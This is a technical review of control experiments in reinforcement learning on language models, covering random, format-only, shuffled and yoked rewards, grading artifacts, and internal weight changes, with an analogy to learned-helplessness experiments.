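Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on either a narrow set of 100 problems from DeepScaleR or a broad set of 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. For OLMo 3, the narrow set had 100 mathematics prompts, and the broad set had 10,000 prompts divided equally among mathematics, code and instruction following. The OLMo 3 results below are for the supervised fine-tuned version.

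| Model and prompts | Entropy | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, narrow | stays low | rise on MATH and AMC |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, broad | jumps at the first step and stays high | barely rise on MATH, fall on AMC |
| OLMo 3, narrow | falls slightly | GSM8K falls from 86% to about 32%, other tests by 2 to 3 points |
| OLMo 3, broad | rises, with a spike near step 400 | collapse on all three tests |

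The other tests for OLMo 3 were MMLU, which covers general knowledge, and IFEval, which covers following instructions. The team tracked entropy by fixing a set of answers before training and measuring how uncertain the model was at each token in those answers. On the broad set, entropy rose equally for all three subjects and for prompts the model had never trained on. It rose later in the fine-tuned version than in the base model, and later still in the version also trained with DPO.

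Clay and colleagues' explanation for the pattern is that a model samples its likely answers most often, so a random reward reinforces them most often. They argue that on a narrow set of prompts this sharpens whatever the model already tends to do, which helps if those answers are right, but on a broad set it rewards every kind of behavior and erodes what the model has learned.

The first step of this explanation is incomplete, because the average update is zero without clipping. The explanation also doesn't fit the OLMo 3 result on mathematics well. A model that solves 86% of GSM8K problems usually gives the right answer, so sharpening should have helped it. The 100 training problems may have been much harder for the model than GSM8K, in which case sharpening could have made its usual mistakes more likely, but the paper doesn't give its accuracy on them.

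The narrow and broad sets also differ in subject and number of prompts, and the narrow one repeats each prompt far more often. Shao and colleagues saw the gain in Qwen2.5-Math-7B when they trained on the full DeepScaleR collection, so heavy repetition of 100 problems isn't necessary for the gain. That makes subject the more likely cause for this model. For OLMo 2, however, unrelated exam questions did at least as well as arithmetic problems when they came with the mathematics instruction. Both results would make sense if the training prompts have to resemble the test prompts in either subject or wording.

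### Matching the explanations to the findings

*Checking the Checkers* provides a baseline expectation for random rewards. Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong answers that earn a reward and ρ⁻ the share of right answers that don't. In the theory that the review summarizes, the speed of learning is proportional to

$$J = 1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-}$$

If each answer is rewarded at random with probability p, then ρ⁺ = p and ρ⁻ = 1 − p, so J is zero for any p. The model should then drift without learning, and experiments on code generation agree with this. In another study covered by the review, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards were inverted on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without inversions, but it failed to learn when they were inverted on half.

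The review concludes that a model with strong existing habits can depart from this prediction. Clipping, contamination and model strength are three possible reasons. The checkpoint and prompt experiments suggest a fourth, the combination of starting model and prompt. A fifth possible reason is that the starting score is artificially low and many kinds of change can raise it.

| Explanation | Findings it covers | Findings it misses |
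|---|---|---|
| Clipping favors likely tokens | Rising token probabilities and falling entropy in Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Gains in runs without clipping |
| Leaked test questions | Gains on MATH-500 but no clear ones on AIME 2025 | Large gains on newly generated word problems |
| Strong models lose less | Smoother training at high accuracy, gains in QwQ-32B and a distilled Llama | The collapse of OLMo 3 on GSM8K |
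| Starting model and prompt | Different responses to identical rewards, and to prompts with and without an instruction | Erratic differences between neighboring checkpoints |
| An artificially low starting score | Qwen2.5-Math-7B scoring about 70% both after training and with a better prompt | Gains in mid-training OLMo 2, which still starts at 14.5% when grading ignores invented questions |

The case against clipping as a necessary cause is stronger now that it rests on more than one model. The runs on identical answers used no clipping. In earlier OLMo 2 runs by Mao and colleagues, clipping was on, but no token left the permitted range. Even so, 5 of the 15 runs with random rewards and four answers per problem gained more than 10 points. Clay and colleagues' results also show that entropy can rise or fall depending on the prompts, so clipping alone doesn't determine which happens.

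Leaked questions are still the best explanation for much of what happens on MATH-500, where Yan and colleagues found signs of recall inside the model. But they don't explain an OLMo 2 run that rose from 13.5% to 77.5% on newly generated problems. Such runs are a minority, and other tests on new arithmetic found little or no benefit. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reported at most small, unstable gains. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) generated expressions with up to three operations on numbers of two to six digits, and found that random rewards did not improve on the starting model and often made it worse. That study used small instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, which may have had fewer bad output patterns for training to correct than the OLMo 2 base checkpoints.

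The strength explanation fits the mid-training checkpoints poorly. The two largest average gains came from the checkpoints with the lowest starting scores, 11.5% and 13.5%. Chen and colleagues could reply that a greedy test score is a crude measure of strength, and that their argument concerns answers sampled during training. But that argument would still not explain why two models respond differently to identical answers.

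Differences in starting model and prompt explain the most findings, partly because this explanation is the least specific. It identifies what the outcome depends on but gives no mechanism, and Mao and colleagues' account does not predict that random rewards would gain 13.3 points at one checkpoint and lose 8.8 at a checkpoint 5 billion tokens later. Much of that difference could be chance, since each checkpoint had eight runs and outcomes ranged from 0% to 90%. The average gain of 3.7 points across mid-training is also not far from the drift that the theory predicts at J = 0.

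The evidence also comes mostly from Qwen models, which 44 of the 46 studies in *Checking the Checkers* that train a model use. Results can differ within other families too. The random-reward run in *Olmo 3* improved no benchmark, but a late mid-training checkpoint of OLMo 3 gained 17.7 points on average in experiments by Mao and colleagues. The two runs used different prompts and tests, and the Olmo team had removed training problems that overlapped with the model's earlier data. A published random-reward result therefore can't replace a new control, which has to start from the same checkpoint as the real run and use the same prompts.

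## Controls in logic training, and the share of gains due to answer format

In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model with 4 billion weights, on invented logic puzzles, and its scores on mathematics and science tests also rose. Exposure to the puzzles, or reinforcement learning with any reward at all, might have been enough to cause those gains. To test these possibilities, they ran three controls with the same starting model and prompts.

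### Logic puzzles with invented words

Each puzzle lists facts and rules such as "If Alice is abcde, Alice is bcdef", followed by four statements, exactly one of which can be derived. A program builds the puzzle backwards by giving each statement a complete chain of supporting facts and rules, then breaking three of the chains by deleting one link or reversing a claim. The properties are random five-letter strings, so knowledge of the world doesn't help, and the model has to follow the chains to find the intact one. The puzzles in this experiment needed up to eight steps and used "and", "or", "not" and rules that apply to everyone.

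In the real run, an answer earned a reward if it put the right statement between two answer tags. The model wrote eight answers per puzzle, and each step trained it on 256 puzzles. It passed 90% on new puzzles after 98 steps, or about 200,000 answers, and Wang and colleagues matched the other runs to that number:

- Supervised training used 100,000 correct derivations, each of them twice.
- Format-only training rewarded any answer in the required format, right or wrong.
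- Random-reward training assigned rewards without regard to correctness.

The average in the table covers six mathematics tests and two science tests. The last two columns are separate tests of logical reasoning.

| Training | New puzzles | Average of eight tests | BBH logic tasks | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 49.4% | 84.6% | 64.7% |
| Correct rewards | 90.3% | 55.7% | 93.4% | 75.1% |
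| Supervised | 97.3% | 24.1% | 35.9% | 4.1% |
| Format-only rewards | 37.4% | 49.4% | 85.2% | 62.5% |
| Random rewards | 32.2% | 48.1% | 84.0% | 61.5% |

Supervised training produced the best puzzle solver but halved the average score on the eight tests. After one pass through the derivations, the model solved 89.8% of new puzzles, almost exactly as many as the model trained on correct rewards. But its average on the eight tests had already fallen to 25.0%, 30 points below that of the reward-trained model.

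Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse to forgetting, but the style of the derivations may also have contributed. In correct answers to new puzzles, the supervised model made an average of 6.6 assertions, compared with 50.5 for the model trained on correct rewards. Answering as briefly as the supervised model did would hurt performance on competition mathematics. Supervised training also used a learning rate ten times higher than the reinforcement learning runs. Because this control damaged the model so much, it is a poor measure of what the puzzles contribute. Supervised training on the model's own correct answers, at the lower learning rate, would be a fairer test.

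Random rewards lowered the eight-test average by 1.33 points. This is weak evidence of harm because about 70% of the fall came from the three smallest tests, AMC 2023 and two years of AIME, where a few problems can noticeably change the score. Format-only rewards changed the average by 0.03 points. Correct rewards raised it by 6.33 points, with gains on all eight tests.

### When a control fails to reproduce a gain

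The simplest explanation is that correctness mattered, at least for this model with these settings. Alternatively, the random rewards may have trained the model more weakly, because the two runs could differ in how many groups of answers affected training.

This experiment used DAPO, which removes much of that difference by discarding groups with equal rewards and filling the batch from the rest. A step in the random-reward run should therefore have used about as many effective groups as a step in the real-reward run. Random-reward training also clearly changed the model, shortening its average answer from 1,700 tokens to 1,200.

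The format-only run is harder to judge because it may have updated the model less than the real run did. If the model already follows the format 99% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight contain both a success and a failure, so the program has to generate about 3,300 puzzles to find 256 usable ones. If the program stopped before filling the batch, the model was updated less in this control.

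Even with a full batch, the correct-reward and random-reward runs differ in other ways. Updates from random rewards partly cancel out. Answers also grew to 5,600 tokens under correct rewards, more than four times their length under random rewards, so the correct-reward run trained on far more text in the same number of steps.

Correct rewards may help partly by making answers longer, since a model that checks more cases solves more problems. Wang and colleagues didn't run a control that rewards long answers whether or not they are right. If that control raised the eight-test average, some of the gain would come from writing more, and rewarding correctness would help mainly because it encourages long answers on these puzzles.

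Wang and colleagues give one result for each control, and the OLMo 2 experiments showed that runs with random rewards can end very far apart. A few more seeds would make the failure to improve more convincing. There is little doubt about the training task itself, though, because puzzle scores ended 2 points below the start with random rewards and 56 points above it with correct rewards.

### Rewarding the format alone

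The usual reward in RLVR requires that the grading program can find an answer and that the answer is right. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) describes correct format as "necessary but insufficient" for a correct answer. A format-only reward keeps only the first condition, so it can teach the model where to put its answer but not which of two readable answers is right.

A format-only reward is a useful step between random and correct rewards. On the logic puzzles, the format-only run beat the random-reward run by 5 points, which estimates the gain from information about format, and the correct-reward run beat the format-only run by 53 points, which estimates the gain from correctness. On MATH-500, the format reward alone gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B about half the gain that correct rewards did, so the share due to format depends heavily on the model and the test.

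An answer cut off at the length limit has no closing tag, and a model whose reasoning has gone wrong is probably more likely to reach that limit. A format reward would then still favour correct answers slightly.

A format-only control can also teach habits that the real run doesn't. Under format-only rewards, Qwen3-4B's answers shrank to 900 tokens, about half their original length. Wang and colleagues don't explain this, but *FrameThinker* (2025) describes a similar problem in a model that answers questions about videos. When the format reward was large, the model learned to give a final answer at once, even a guess, because every intermediate action risked a format error. In a real run, the reward for correct answers discourages this habit. A format-only control may therefore score lower than the real run's format learning would on its own, and so understate the contribution of format.

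In the logic experiment, training required answer tags but the eight tests required a boxed answer, so the format-only run never practised the format used in the tests. Its average stayed flat, but that doesn't rule out the possibility that the real run got better at presenting boxed answers. Checking this would require looking at the answers.

### Scoring the same answers twice

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) did this without new training, using models that other teams had already trained. It scores each written answer from a base model and its RLVR successor with two programs. The first is a public grading program of the kind researchers ordinarily use, many of which read only a boxed answer. The second is Lyu's own, which accepts an answer wherever the model explicitly states it, for example in a box or after "the answer is".

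A program that reads only the box gives no credit to a wrong answer, and none to a right answer in plain text. The second program credits the right answer and still rejects the wrong one. In one example from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Qwen2.5-7B ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." and its successor put the same letter in a box. Over 500 such questions, the box-only program found a gain of 30.6 points from training, and Lyu's program found 9.8. The share of the gain due to format is

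$$\frac{g_{\text{public}} - g_{\text{fixed}}}{g_{\text{public}}} = \frac{30.6 - 9.8}{30.6} \approx 68\%$$

where g is the gain that each program finds.

Lyu calculated such gains for three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics (MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge) and four pairs of models trained on mathematics, three from the Qwen family and one from Mistral. Each comparison used one pair, one test, one prompt and one public grading program. Over 46 comparisons, the average gain was 22.5 points when graded by the public programs and 4.0 points when graded by Lyu's. Answer format therefore accounted for 82.2% of the gain measured by the public programs (95% interval 77.4% to 87.2%).

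The interval covers only the choice of questions. The 46 comparisons reuse the same answers many times and rest on three base models, so they say less about other models than their number suggests. The estimate also moves with the method:

| What changes | Comparisons | Share due to format |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 46 | 82.2% |
| Only prompts that ask for a box | 23 | 78.8% |
| Every comparison with a non-zero gain | 96 | 75.0% |
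| Language models read the answers | 46 | 77.1% |
| Only the public program from Qwen2.5-Math | 9 | 56.2% |
| A separate pair with 32 billion weights | 9 | 2.1% |

Lyu wrote the second program, so the language-model readers are an important check. They were given 2,720 of the responses without the names of the models that wrote them or the correct answers. When Lyu's program found an answer, the readers found the same one 98.6% of the time. The Qwen2.5-Math program gives a lower share because it also looks for letters in the text, so it misses fewer of the base models' answers. On the ARC-Challenge example, it found a gain of only 1.0 point, and Lyu accepts that 9.8 is too high there.

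Lyu counts responses that state no answer as wrong. With a third prompt, tried on one pair and one test, the base model stated no readable answer 45% of the time, and only 31% of the gain was due to format. Most of the remaining gain came from the trained model giving an answer more often. Whether that counts as format or ability depends partly on how the terms are defined.

The 32-billion-weight pair is the clearest exception. Its base model boxed 99.2% of its answers when the prompt asked for a box, so it had little left to learn about format. But seven of the nine comparisons used the other prompt, with which neither model boxed many answers. In those seven, the box-only programs measured gains of about the right size from a small fraction of the answers, so the 2.1% figure is partly a coincidence.

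These figures are not estimates for published results. Lyu generated the answers with new prompts, while the team that released most of the trained models had used different ones, along with a grading program that also reads letters in the text. The method also can't show that correct rewards produced the remaining 4.0 points. Random rewards might have produced some of them, and testing this would require a control run from the same base models.

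### Rewarding correct answers in any format

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, ran the reverse of a format-only control. Their usual reward for GSM8K problems required the right number after four hash marks, and the control rewarded the right number without requiring the marks. The test counted only answers after the marks. Over three seeds, a small Qwen2.5 model gained 62.7 points with the usual reward and 7.3 with the control. A SmolLM2 model gained 31.2 points with the usual reward and lost 0.8 with the control.

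Scoring the same answers under two rules gave a similar result. In one run, the Qwen model went from 11.1% to 75.4% under the strict rule, but gained only 4.6 points when a missing mark was not penalized. Chang and colleagues also had people judge a sample of the answers. The gain under the strict rule exceeded the gain in correct answers by at least 34 points, but the sample was too small to show whether correctness had improved at all.

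The starting model's formatting habits explain much of the variation. When Chang and colleagues changed the required answer format from hash marks to a box, in both the prompt and the reward, the same Qwen model gained 6.9 points instead of 69.1, presumably because it already boxed most of its answers. Lyu likewise found almost no format gain on GSM8K and MATH-500 with box-only programs, because the base models already boxed at least 96% of their readable answers there.

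The share of gains due to format also depends on when training stops. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a small Qwen2.5 model on mathematics. In a short run, the share of answers in the required format rose from 9% to 53% and strict accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, while accuracy regardless of format changed much less. They then continued for 2,000 steps from the point where training seemed to have levelled off, and accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. The size of this rise is uncertain because the percentages are consistent with a test of only 120 problems, where it would amount to 13 problems. But a format-only control could match most of the gain in strict accuracy early on and still fall behind later, which is a reason to compare it with the main run at several points in training.

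## Twin models that receive the same rewards, earned or unearned

Coin-flip rewards don't depend on the model's answers, and they also arrive at a constant rate, whereas earned rewards become more frequent as a model improves. The changing rate could itself affect what training does to the weights. Schulz removed this difference by giving one copy of a model exactly the rewards that another copy had earned. Psychologists developed this method in experiments on animals, and the main objection to it also comes from psychology.

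### Dogs that could not end a shock

Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, gave 64 electric shocks to each dog in two groups of eight. Dogs in the Escape group could end a shock by pressing a panel with their heads. Dogs in the other group, the yoked group, received shocks that lasted as long as the Escape group's did on average, whether or not they pressed. A third group received no shocks. A day later, every dog had ten trials in a box where it could escape or avoid a shock by jumping over a barrier.

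| Group | Mean time to jump | Dogs that failed to escape at least 9 of 10 times |
|---|---|---|
| Escape | 27.0 seconds | 0 of 8 |
| Yoked | 48.2 seconds | 6 of 8 |
| No earlier shocks | 25.9 seconds | 1 of 8 |

Shock alone can't explain the failures, because the Escape group received just as much. Seligman and Maier proposed that the yoked dogs stopped trying because they had learned that nothing they did would end a shock, an idea known as learned helplessness.

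Maier and Seligman (1976), in *Learned Helplessness*, later gave an exact definition of control. An animal controls an outcome if some response changes the outcome's probability:

$$P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{response}) \neq P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{no response})$$

If the response is a right answer and the outcome is a reward, the difference between these probabilities is the quantity J from *Checking the Checkers*, which is zero when coin flips decide the rewards.

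### Church's objection

In 1964 the psychologist Russell Church argued that yoking is biased because the two animals in a pair are different individuals. *Learned helplessness in chickens* (Job, 1987) explains how this bias could produce apparent helplessness. Suppose that half of all animals are sensitive to shock, that sensitive animals end shocks quickly when they can, and that only long shocks harm them. Animals with control escape harm, since the sensitive ones keep their shocks short. But a quarter of the yoked animals are sensitive and have an insensitive partner, so they get long shocks. The yoked group does worse even if control has no effect, and testing more pairs doesn't remove the bias.

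Church also pointed out that an animal's sensitivity can change from moment to moment. Unlike a yoked animal, an animal with control can end a shock sooner when it hurts more.

Maier and Seligman dismissed the objection in a footnote, arguing that their yoked animals were the experimental group, not the control group. But relabeling the groups doesn't remove a bias between them, and experiments have found that the bias can matter. In *Bias in Avoidance-Yoked Eyelid Conditioning Comparisons*, Cormier (1974) tested several kinds of yoking on 228 rabbits learning to blink. He concluded that the difference between yoked rabbits and those with control came from the bias.

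Job's own experiment counts against the bias as an explanation of helplessness. He yoked two chickens to each chicken that had control, so that both received the same shocks. If the pattern of shocks determined performance, the two should have performed similarly, but their response times were uncorrelated (r = .02). This is weak evidence, because there were only nine pairs and the simple assumptions above predict a correlation of only about one third. Stronger evidence is that 16 of the 18 yoked chickens showed the effect, while even Job's more generous version of the bias predicts it in only half.

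Two copies of a language model start with identical weights, so they are equally sensitive to rewards. Random draws of answers and rewards soon make them different, but these draws are equally likely to favor either copy, and their effects average out over many pairs. The copies need different random seeds for sampling, because with the same seed they would give the same answers at first, and the yoked copy would receive the rewards its own answers had earned.

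Using copies fully answers the objection about individual differences, but only partly answers the one about changes over time. Once training begins, the rewards continue to fit the current state of the copy that earns them, but fit its twin less and less. Because the two models start out identical, this mismatch results from one copy's control over the rewards. But it makes it harder to tell which effect of that control influences later learning.

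### A two-turn button game

Schulz trained copies of Qwen3-0.6B on a text game in which the model answers A or B twice. The contingent copy, whose rewards depended on its answers, received a reward with probability 0.9 after answering B and then A, and with probability 0.1 after any other sequence. The yoked copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both copies also lost 0.2 whenever they started with B, a penalty that represents the effort of pressing the panel. The yoked copy could therefore still learn to avoid starting with B, so its training was not strictly content-free.

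Schulz had taught the model to answer BA in this game and AB in a second one. Training then consisted of 64 updates, each based on eight plays of the first game. Every update also included ordinary supervised practice on the second game, and this practice was the same for all copies.

Both copies then learned a new version of the game with the answers X and Y. Schulz cleared the prompt and reset the optimizer so that only the weights could carry over any effect of the earlier training. He also standardized the scale of the trained weights without changing the models' answers, because scale alone can affect how fast a network learns.

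Each copy learned four target sequences in separate runs of 32 updates. Its gain was its average expected reward, net of the cost, over several measurements during this training, minus the value before the first update. The table gives the differences in gain in percentage points, averaged over the four targets:

| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval | Positive in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contingent minus yoked | 4.02 | 2.76 to 5.16 | 8 of 8 pairs |
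| The same, from new starting checkpoints | 3.02 | 2.47 to 3.57 | 8 of 8 checkpoints |
| The same, with Qwen3-1.7B | 3.90 | 2.29 to 5.51 | 4 of 4 checkpoints |
| Contingent minus no reward learning | 3.81 | 3.29 to 4.34 | 8 of 8 checkpoints |
| Yoked minus no reward learning | 0.56 | −0.22 to 1.50 | 6 of 8 checkpoints |

The contingent copies learned faster but didn't end up better, since both kinds of copy came close to the maximum after 16 updates. On the targets that repeat one answer, XX and YY, the contingent copies started slightly behind their twins, but after four updates they were ahead by 9.66 and 12.21 points in the probability of the right sequence. Their lower start gave them more room to gain, but that can't explain why they overtook their twins. On the reverse of the rewarded sequence, their advantage was only 0.61 points across the new starting checkpoints, with an interval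 that includes zero.

The last two rows of the table use copies that practiced the second game but did no reward learning. They learned the new game about as fast as the yoked copies, so unearned rewards did little harm and earned rewards helped. In the dog experiments, by contrast, the yoked group did far worse than dogs that had never been shocked. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023) have since reversed the original explanation of that result in *From helplessness to controllability*. They now think that prolonged shock produces passivity by default, and that learning to control the shock prevents it. Schulz's result agrees with the revised account in one respect, since in both the difference between the groups comes from something the subject with control learns.

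### Practice or control?

The copies' answers diverged widely during training. Over the first eight pairs, the contingent copies answered BA in 4,039 of 4,096 plays, while the yoked copies did so in only 634. The yoked copies answered AA, which avoided the cost, 2,369 times.

The rewards also moved the weights of the two kinds of copy by different amounts. Only 57 of the contingent copies' plays ended in anything but BA, so at least 455 of their 512 updates contained eight identical answers. Schulz's method compares each play's reward with the average of the other seven to set the push from that play. If the eight answers and their prompts are identical, these pushes cancel exactly. Earned rewards therefore added no new push in about nine updates out of ten. The yoked copies' answers varied more, so the pushes from their rewards and costs cancelled much less. As with coin flips in GRPO, the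 control probably did more reward-driven updating than the real run. This probably didn't slow the yoked copies, since copies with no reward learning were no faster.

To find out how much practice contributed, Schulz trained more copies on the contingent copies' answers without the rewards. These copies gained 3.35 points more than copies without reward learning, while the contingent copies gained 3.81 points more. Practicing the same answers could therefore account for about 88% of the benefit.

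### The same answers for both twins

Experiment 2 removed the difference in practice by fixing all the answers before training. Each pair of copies trained on the same answers in the same order, with no penalty for any answer. Every update contained eight plays, two with the answer BA, and exactly two rewards. The contingent copy received the rewards for the two BA plays, while its twin received them for two plays chosen without regard to the answers.

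The new task differed more from the old one than it had in Experiment 1. It had three possible answers, three turns and a different prompt format, and the copies learned it from correct examples instead of rewards. Over the first eight updates, the probability of the right sequence rose 8.67 points more in the contingent copies than in their twins (95% interval 7.71 to 9.45). The contingent copy gained more in all 16 pairs.

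This is strong evidence that the link between answers and rewards matters even when the answers are identical, but it does not separate the effect of control from the effect of steadier training. Each update in Experiment 2 gives every rewarded play a weight of 6/7 and every unrewarded play a weight of −2/7. In the contingent copy, the weights on BA add up to 12/7 in every update, or about 110 over the whole run, so the training pushes steadily toward a single rule. In its twin, the weights on BA average zero, so the training pushes mostly back and forth, and the total over the run would typically be about 5 in one direction or the other by chance.

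Schulz leaves open whether the benefit requires rewards that depend on the answers or only training that pushes consistently in one direction. Results from the copies that practiced without rewards in Experiment 1 suggest that consistent training may be enough. If so, supervised training could produce the same benefit, and "control" would be a misleading name for the cause.

The contingent copies in Experiment 2 also started the new task 2.92 points ahead. Each copy's gain is measured from its own starting point, but a head start can still affect how quickly a probability rises. Experiment 2 did not separate these effects, and it did not include copies without reward learning for comparison.

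### Forecasting the faster learner from the weights

For Experiment 1, Schulz could separate a copy's starting answers from its response to training. He built a linear stand-in for each copy, based on the fact that small changes to a network's weights change its outputs almost in proportion:

$$z(w + \Delta) \approx z(w) + J\Delta$$

Here w is the vector of weights, Δ is a small change to them, and z is the vector of outputs that determine the answers. J is now the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. With the starting outputs and J, one can simulate the 32 updates on the new task without training the copy.

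Two models can give the same answers and have different Jacobians. Suppose both choose X with probability 0.5, but each update raises the log-odds of X by 0.2 in one model and 0.3 in the other. After four updates their probabilities are 0.69 and 0.77, even though a test of their answers before training would have found no difference.

Schulz saved the forecasts before the real training began, and they were accurate. Over the first eight updates, the simulated learning curves were off by 0.51 points on average. The stand-in predicted advantages of 3.08 to 5.39 points for the contingent copies on the four targets, and the observed advantages were 3.27 to 5.39.

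Schulz then gave both twins the Jacobian of the model they had started from, but kept each twin's own starting answers. The predicted advantage nearly vanished, ranging from −1.44 to 0.38 points. Swapping the twins' Jacobians reversed the advantage. The faster learning therefore came from how the twins responded to an update rather than from their starting answers.

This internal change depends on the target signal, and a benchmark score can fail to reveal it. On XX and YY, the copy with the better starting score learned more slowly. A test on the original game would easily have told the twins apart, though, and in Experiment 2 the faster learners also had the higher starting scores. The stand-in has to simulate a particular task, so it predicts only how fast a model will learn that task. It doesn't explain how earned rewards changed the Jacobian.

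The experiments used small models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, and simple button games. They rewarded a rule that the model already followed. In the smaller model, Schulz trained only the feed-forward blocks in the last four of 28 layers, a total of 37.7 million weights. Reasoning training changes far more of a model over a much longer run, and nobody has yet shown that the effect also occurs there.

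Schulz proposes testing for the effect in a real post-training run by assigning rewards at random for a growing share of the prompts. If the effect carries over, later learning should slow down as that share grows. A grader that makes random mistakes would then slow later learning, and this harm wouldn't appear in the scores from the current round of training.

### Coin flips, shuffled rewards and yoking

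A control can break the link between answers and rewards in several ways, and each preserves different features of the real run:

| Rewards in the control | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | The average reward, if the coin's probability is set to match | How rewards vary between prompts and over time |
| True rewards shuffled among answers to one prompt | The number of rewards for each prompt, given the control's own answers | Which answers receive them |
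| True rewards shuffled across a batch | The number of rewards in each batch, given the control's own answers | Which prompts and answers receive them |
| Yoked rewards | Every reward of the real run, in order | Whether rewards fit the control's own answers and progress |

Suppose a model answers a problem eight times and is right every time. The eight rewards are equal, so the group doesn't change the weights in the real run. Shuffling the rewards within the group keeps them equal, so the group has no effect in the control either. Assigning rewards by fair coin flips would almost certainly change the weights, and shuffling across a batch could too, by bringing in zeros from harder problems. Shuffling within each prompt is therefore better than flipping coins when the control has to match how often groups of answers produce an update.

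Shuffled rewards can match the real run's rewards less closely as training goes on, because they depend on the control's accuracy. If the control gets worse, it receives fewer rewards than the real run. Yoking avoids this by copying the real run's rewards. But to keep the number of rewards for each prompt the same, both models have to answer the same prompts in the same order, with the same number of answers to each.

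Only coin-flip rewards, such as those of Mao and colleagues, are fully independent of the answer key. Shuffled and yoked rewards still depend on it. For example, they contain information about which problems are easy, because easy problems earn more rewards. GRPO removes most of this information by comparing rewards within each group, but the key still affects which prompts produce an update. A method that compares rewards across prompts would keep more of this information.

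*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) includes a test that shuffles rewards across a batch. A generator writes programs to train a small model and receives a reward for each program. Shuffling the rewards among the programs in a batch made the results much worse, even though the batch contained the same rewards, so the spread of rewards was not enough to produce the improvement. Schulz's Experiment 2 is also closer to shuffling than to strict yoking, because the control received the same number of rewards in each update but not in the same positions.

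Yoking is most useful when the order of the rewards might matter. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) uses a similar method to test how models that predict people's choices depend on earlier rewards. It replaces one participant's rewards either with another's complete sequence, which keeps the order intact, or with the constant 50 throughout. The two replacements had effects of different sizes even on a simulated participant whose decision rule was known. These edits change a model's input rather than its training, but the same problem can arise in training controls. If coin flips and yoked rewards lead to different internal changes, part of the difference may come from the timing and frequency of the rewards, since neither set indicates which of the model's answers were right.

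## How much of the internal change after reasoning training a control would reproduce

In Schulz's button-game experiments, the twins learned at different speeds because of an internal difference that a score could fail to reflect. Researchers have published many measurements of how reasoning training changes a model internally, but they mostly compare the trained model with its starting point or with a model that had supervised training. Neither comparison shows how much of the change needed correct rewards. We can still make some predictions, because several of these measurements depend on causes that would also be present in a random-reward run.

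### The reproduced share

Suppose that training changes some internal quantity by an amount Δ. The reproduced share is the control's change divided by the real run's change on the same measure:

$$S = \frac{\Delta_{\text{control}}}{\Delta_{\text{real}}}$$

A share of 0 means the control left the quantity unchanged, and a share of 1 means it changed the quantity as much as the real run did. The share can exceed 1. For example, random noise changed the effective rank of Qwen3-0.6B's weights almost four times as much as real post-training did.

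Some measures need a zero point. An untrained model has no update and so no stable rank to start from, but the value for noise can serve instead. Altaf's preference experiment, whose control swapped a random half of the answer pairs, has enough numbers for a full example:

| Measure | Zero point | Real run | Control | Reproduced share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 0.436 (noise) | 0.053 | 0.055 | 99% |
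| Energy in the strongest direction | 0.6% (noise) | 5.8% | 5.7% | 98% |
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | 50% (guessing) | 65% | 51% | 7% |

The control reproduced nearly all of the update's shape but almost none of the learning. The 7% figure is rough because there were only about 190 test pairs.

The share compares the sizes of the updates, but two equally large updates can point in different directions. It therefore needs a second measure based on the cosine between them. The raw cosine is misleading because even two real runs agree very little, with a cosine of 0.084 in this experiment.

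To correct for this, think of each real update as the sum of a part that all real runs have in common and a part that depends on the seed. Among hundreds of millions of weights, the seed-dependent parts of two independent runs are nearly perpendicular, so the cosine between two real runs comes almost entirely from the common part. If a control of the same size contains a fraction D of that common part, its cosine with a real run is smaller by the same factor:

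$$D = \frac{\cos(\text{real},\ \text{control})}{\cos(\text{real},\ \text{second real})}$$

For the first real run, D is 0.040/0.084, or 48%, so the control seems to reproduce about half of the direction. For the second real run, D is 0.001/0.084, or 1%. The control trained on all of the first run's pairs but only 16% of the second's, so most of the 48% may come from shared data.

A study should report both ratios, because in Laubrock's study random labels reproduced between a third and three quarters of the change at the answer position, even though the model's answers followed quite different information. Both ratios become unstable when the denominator is close to zero, so the study should also report the changes themselves.

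### Weights that don't change

A widely cited claim is that RLVR leaves much of the model unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* compared released models with their starting checkpoints and counted the weights whose stored 16-bit values were identical. After RLVR, 36% to 92% of the weights were unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 19% after supervised training.

The share of weights left unchanged depends on the definition of "unchanged". For DeepScaleR-1.5B, a model trained with GRPO on mathematics, the team's strict definition gives 53.8%. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) ignores changes smaller than 0.00001 and reports 77.4% for the same model. It also lists a supervised model with 60.4% of its weights unchanged and a reinforcement-learning model with only 46.5%, so the ranges for the two kinds of training overlap.

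*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* attributes the sparsity of weight updates to the learning rate and the 16-bit format. In GRPO runs on five models, about 99% of the weights received a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% kept the same 16-bit value. The optimizer, Adam, divides each weight's gradient by its typical recent size, so a step is usually about as large as the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size. These runs used a learning rate of 0.000003, which makes most steps too small to change a weight's 16-bit value.

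The stored value of a weight of 0.02 changes only if the weight moves by about 0.02/256, or 0.00008. This takes 26 steps if they all go in the same direction, but typically about 26², or nearly 700, if they go back and forth at random.

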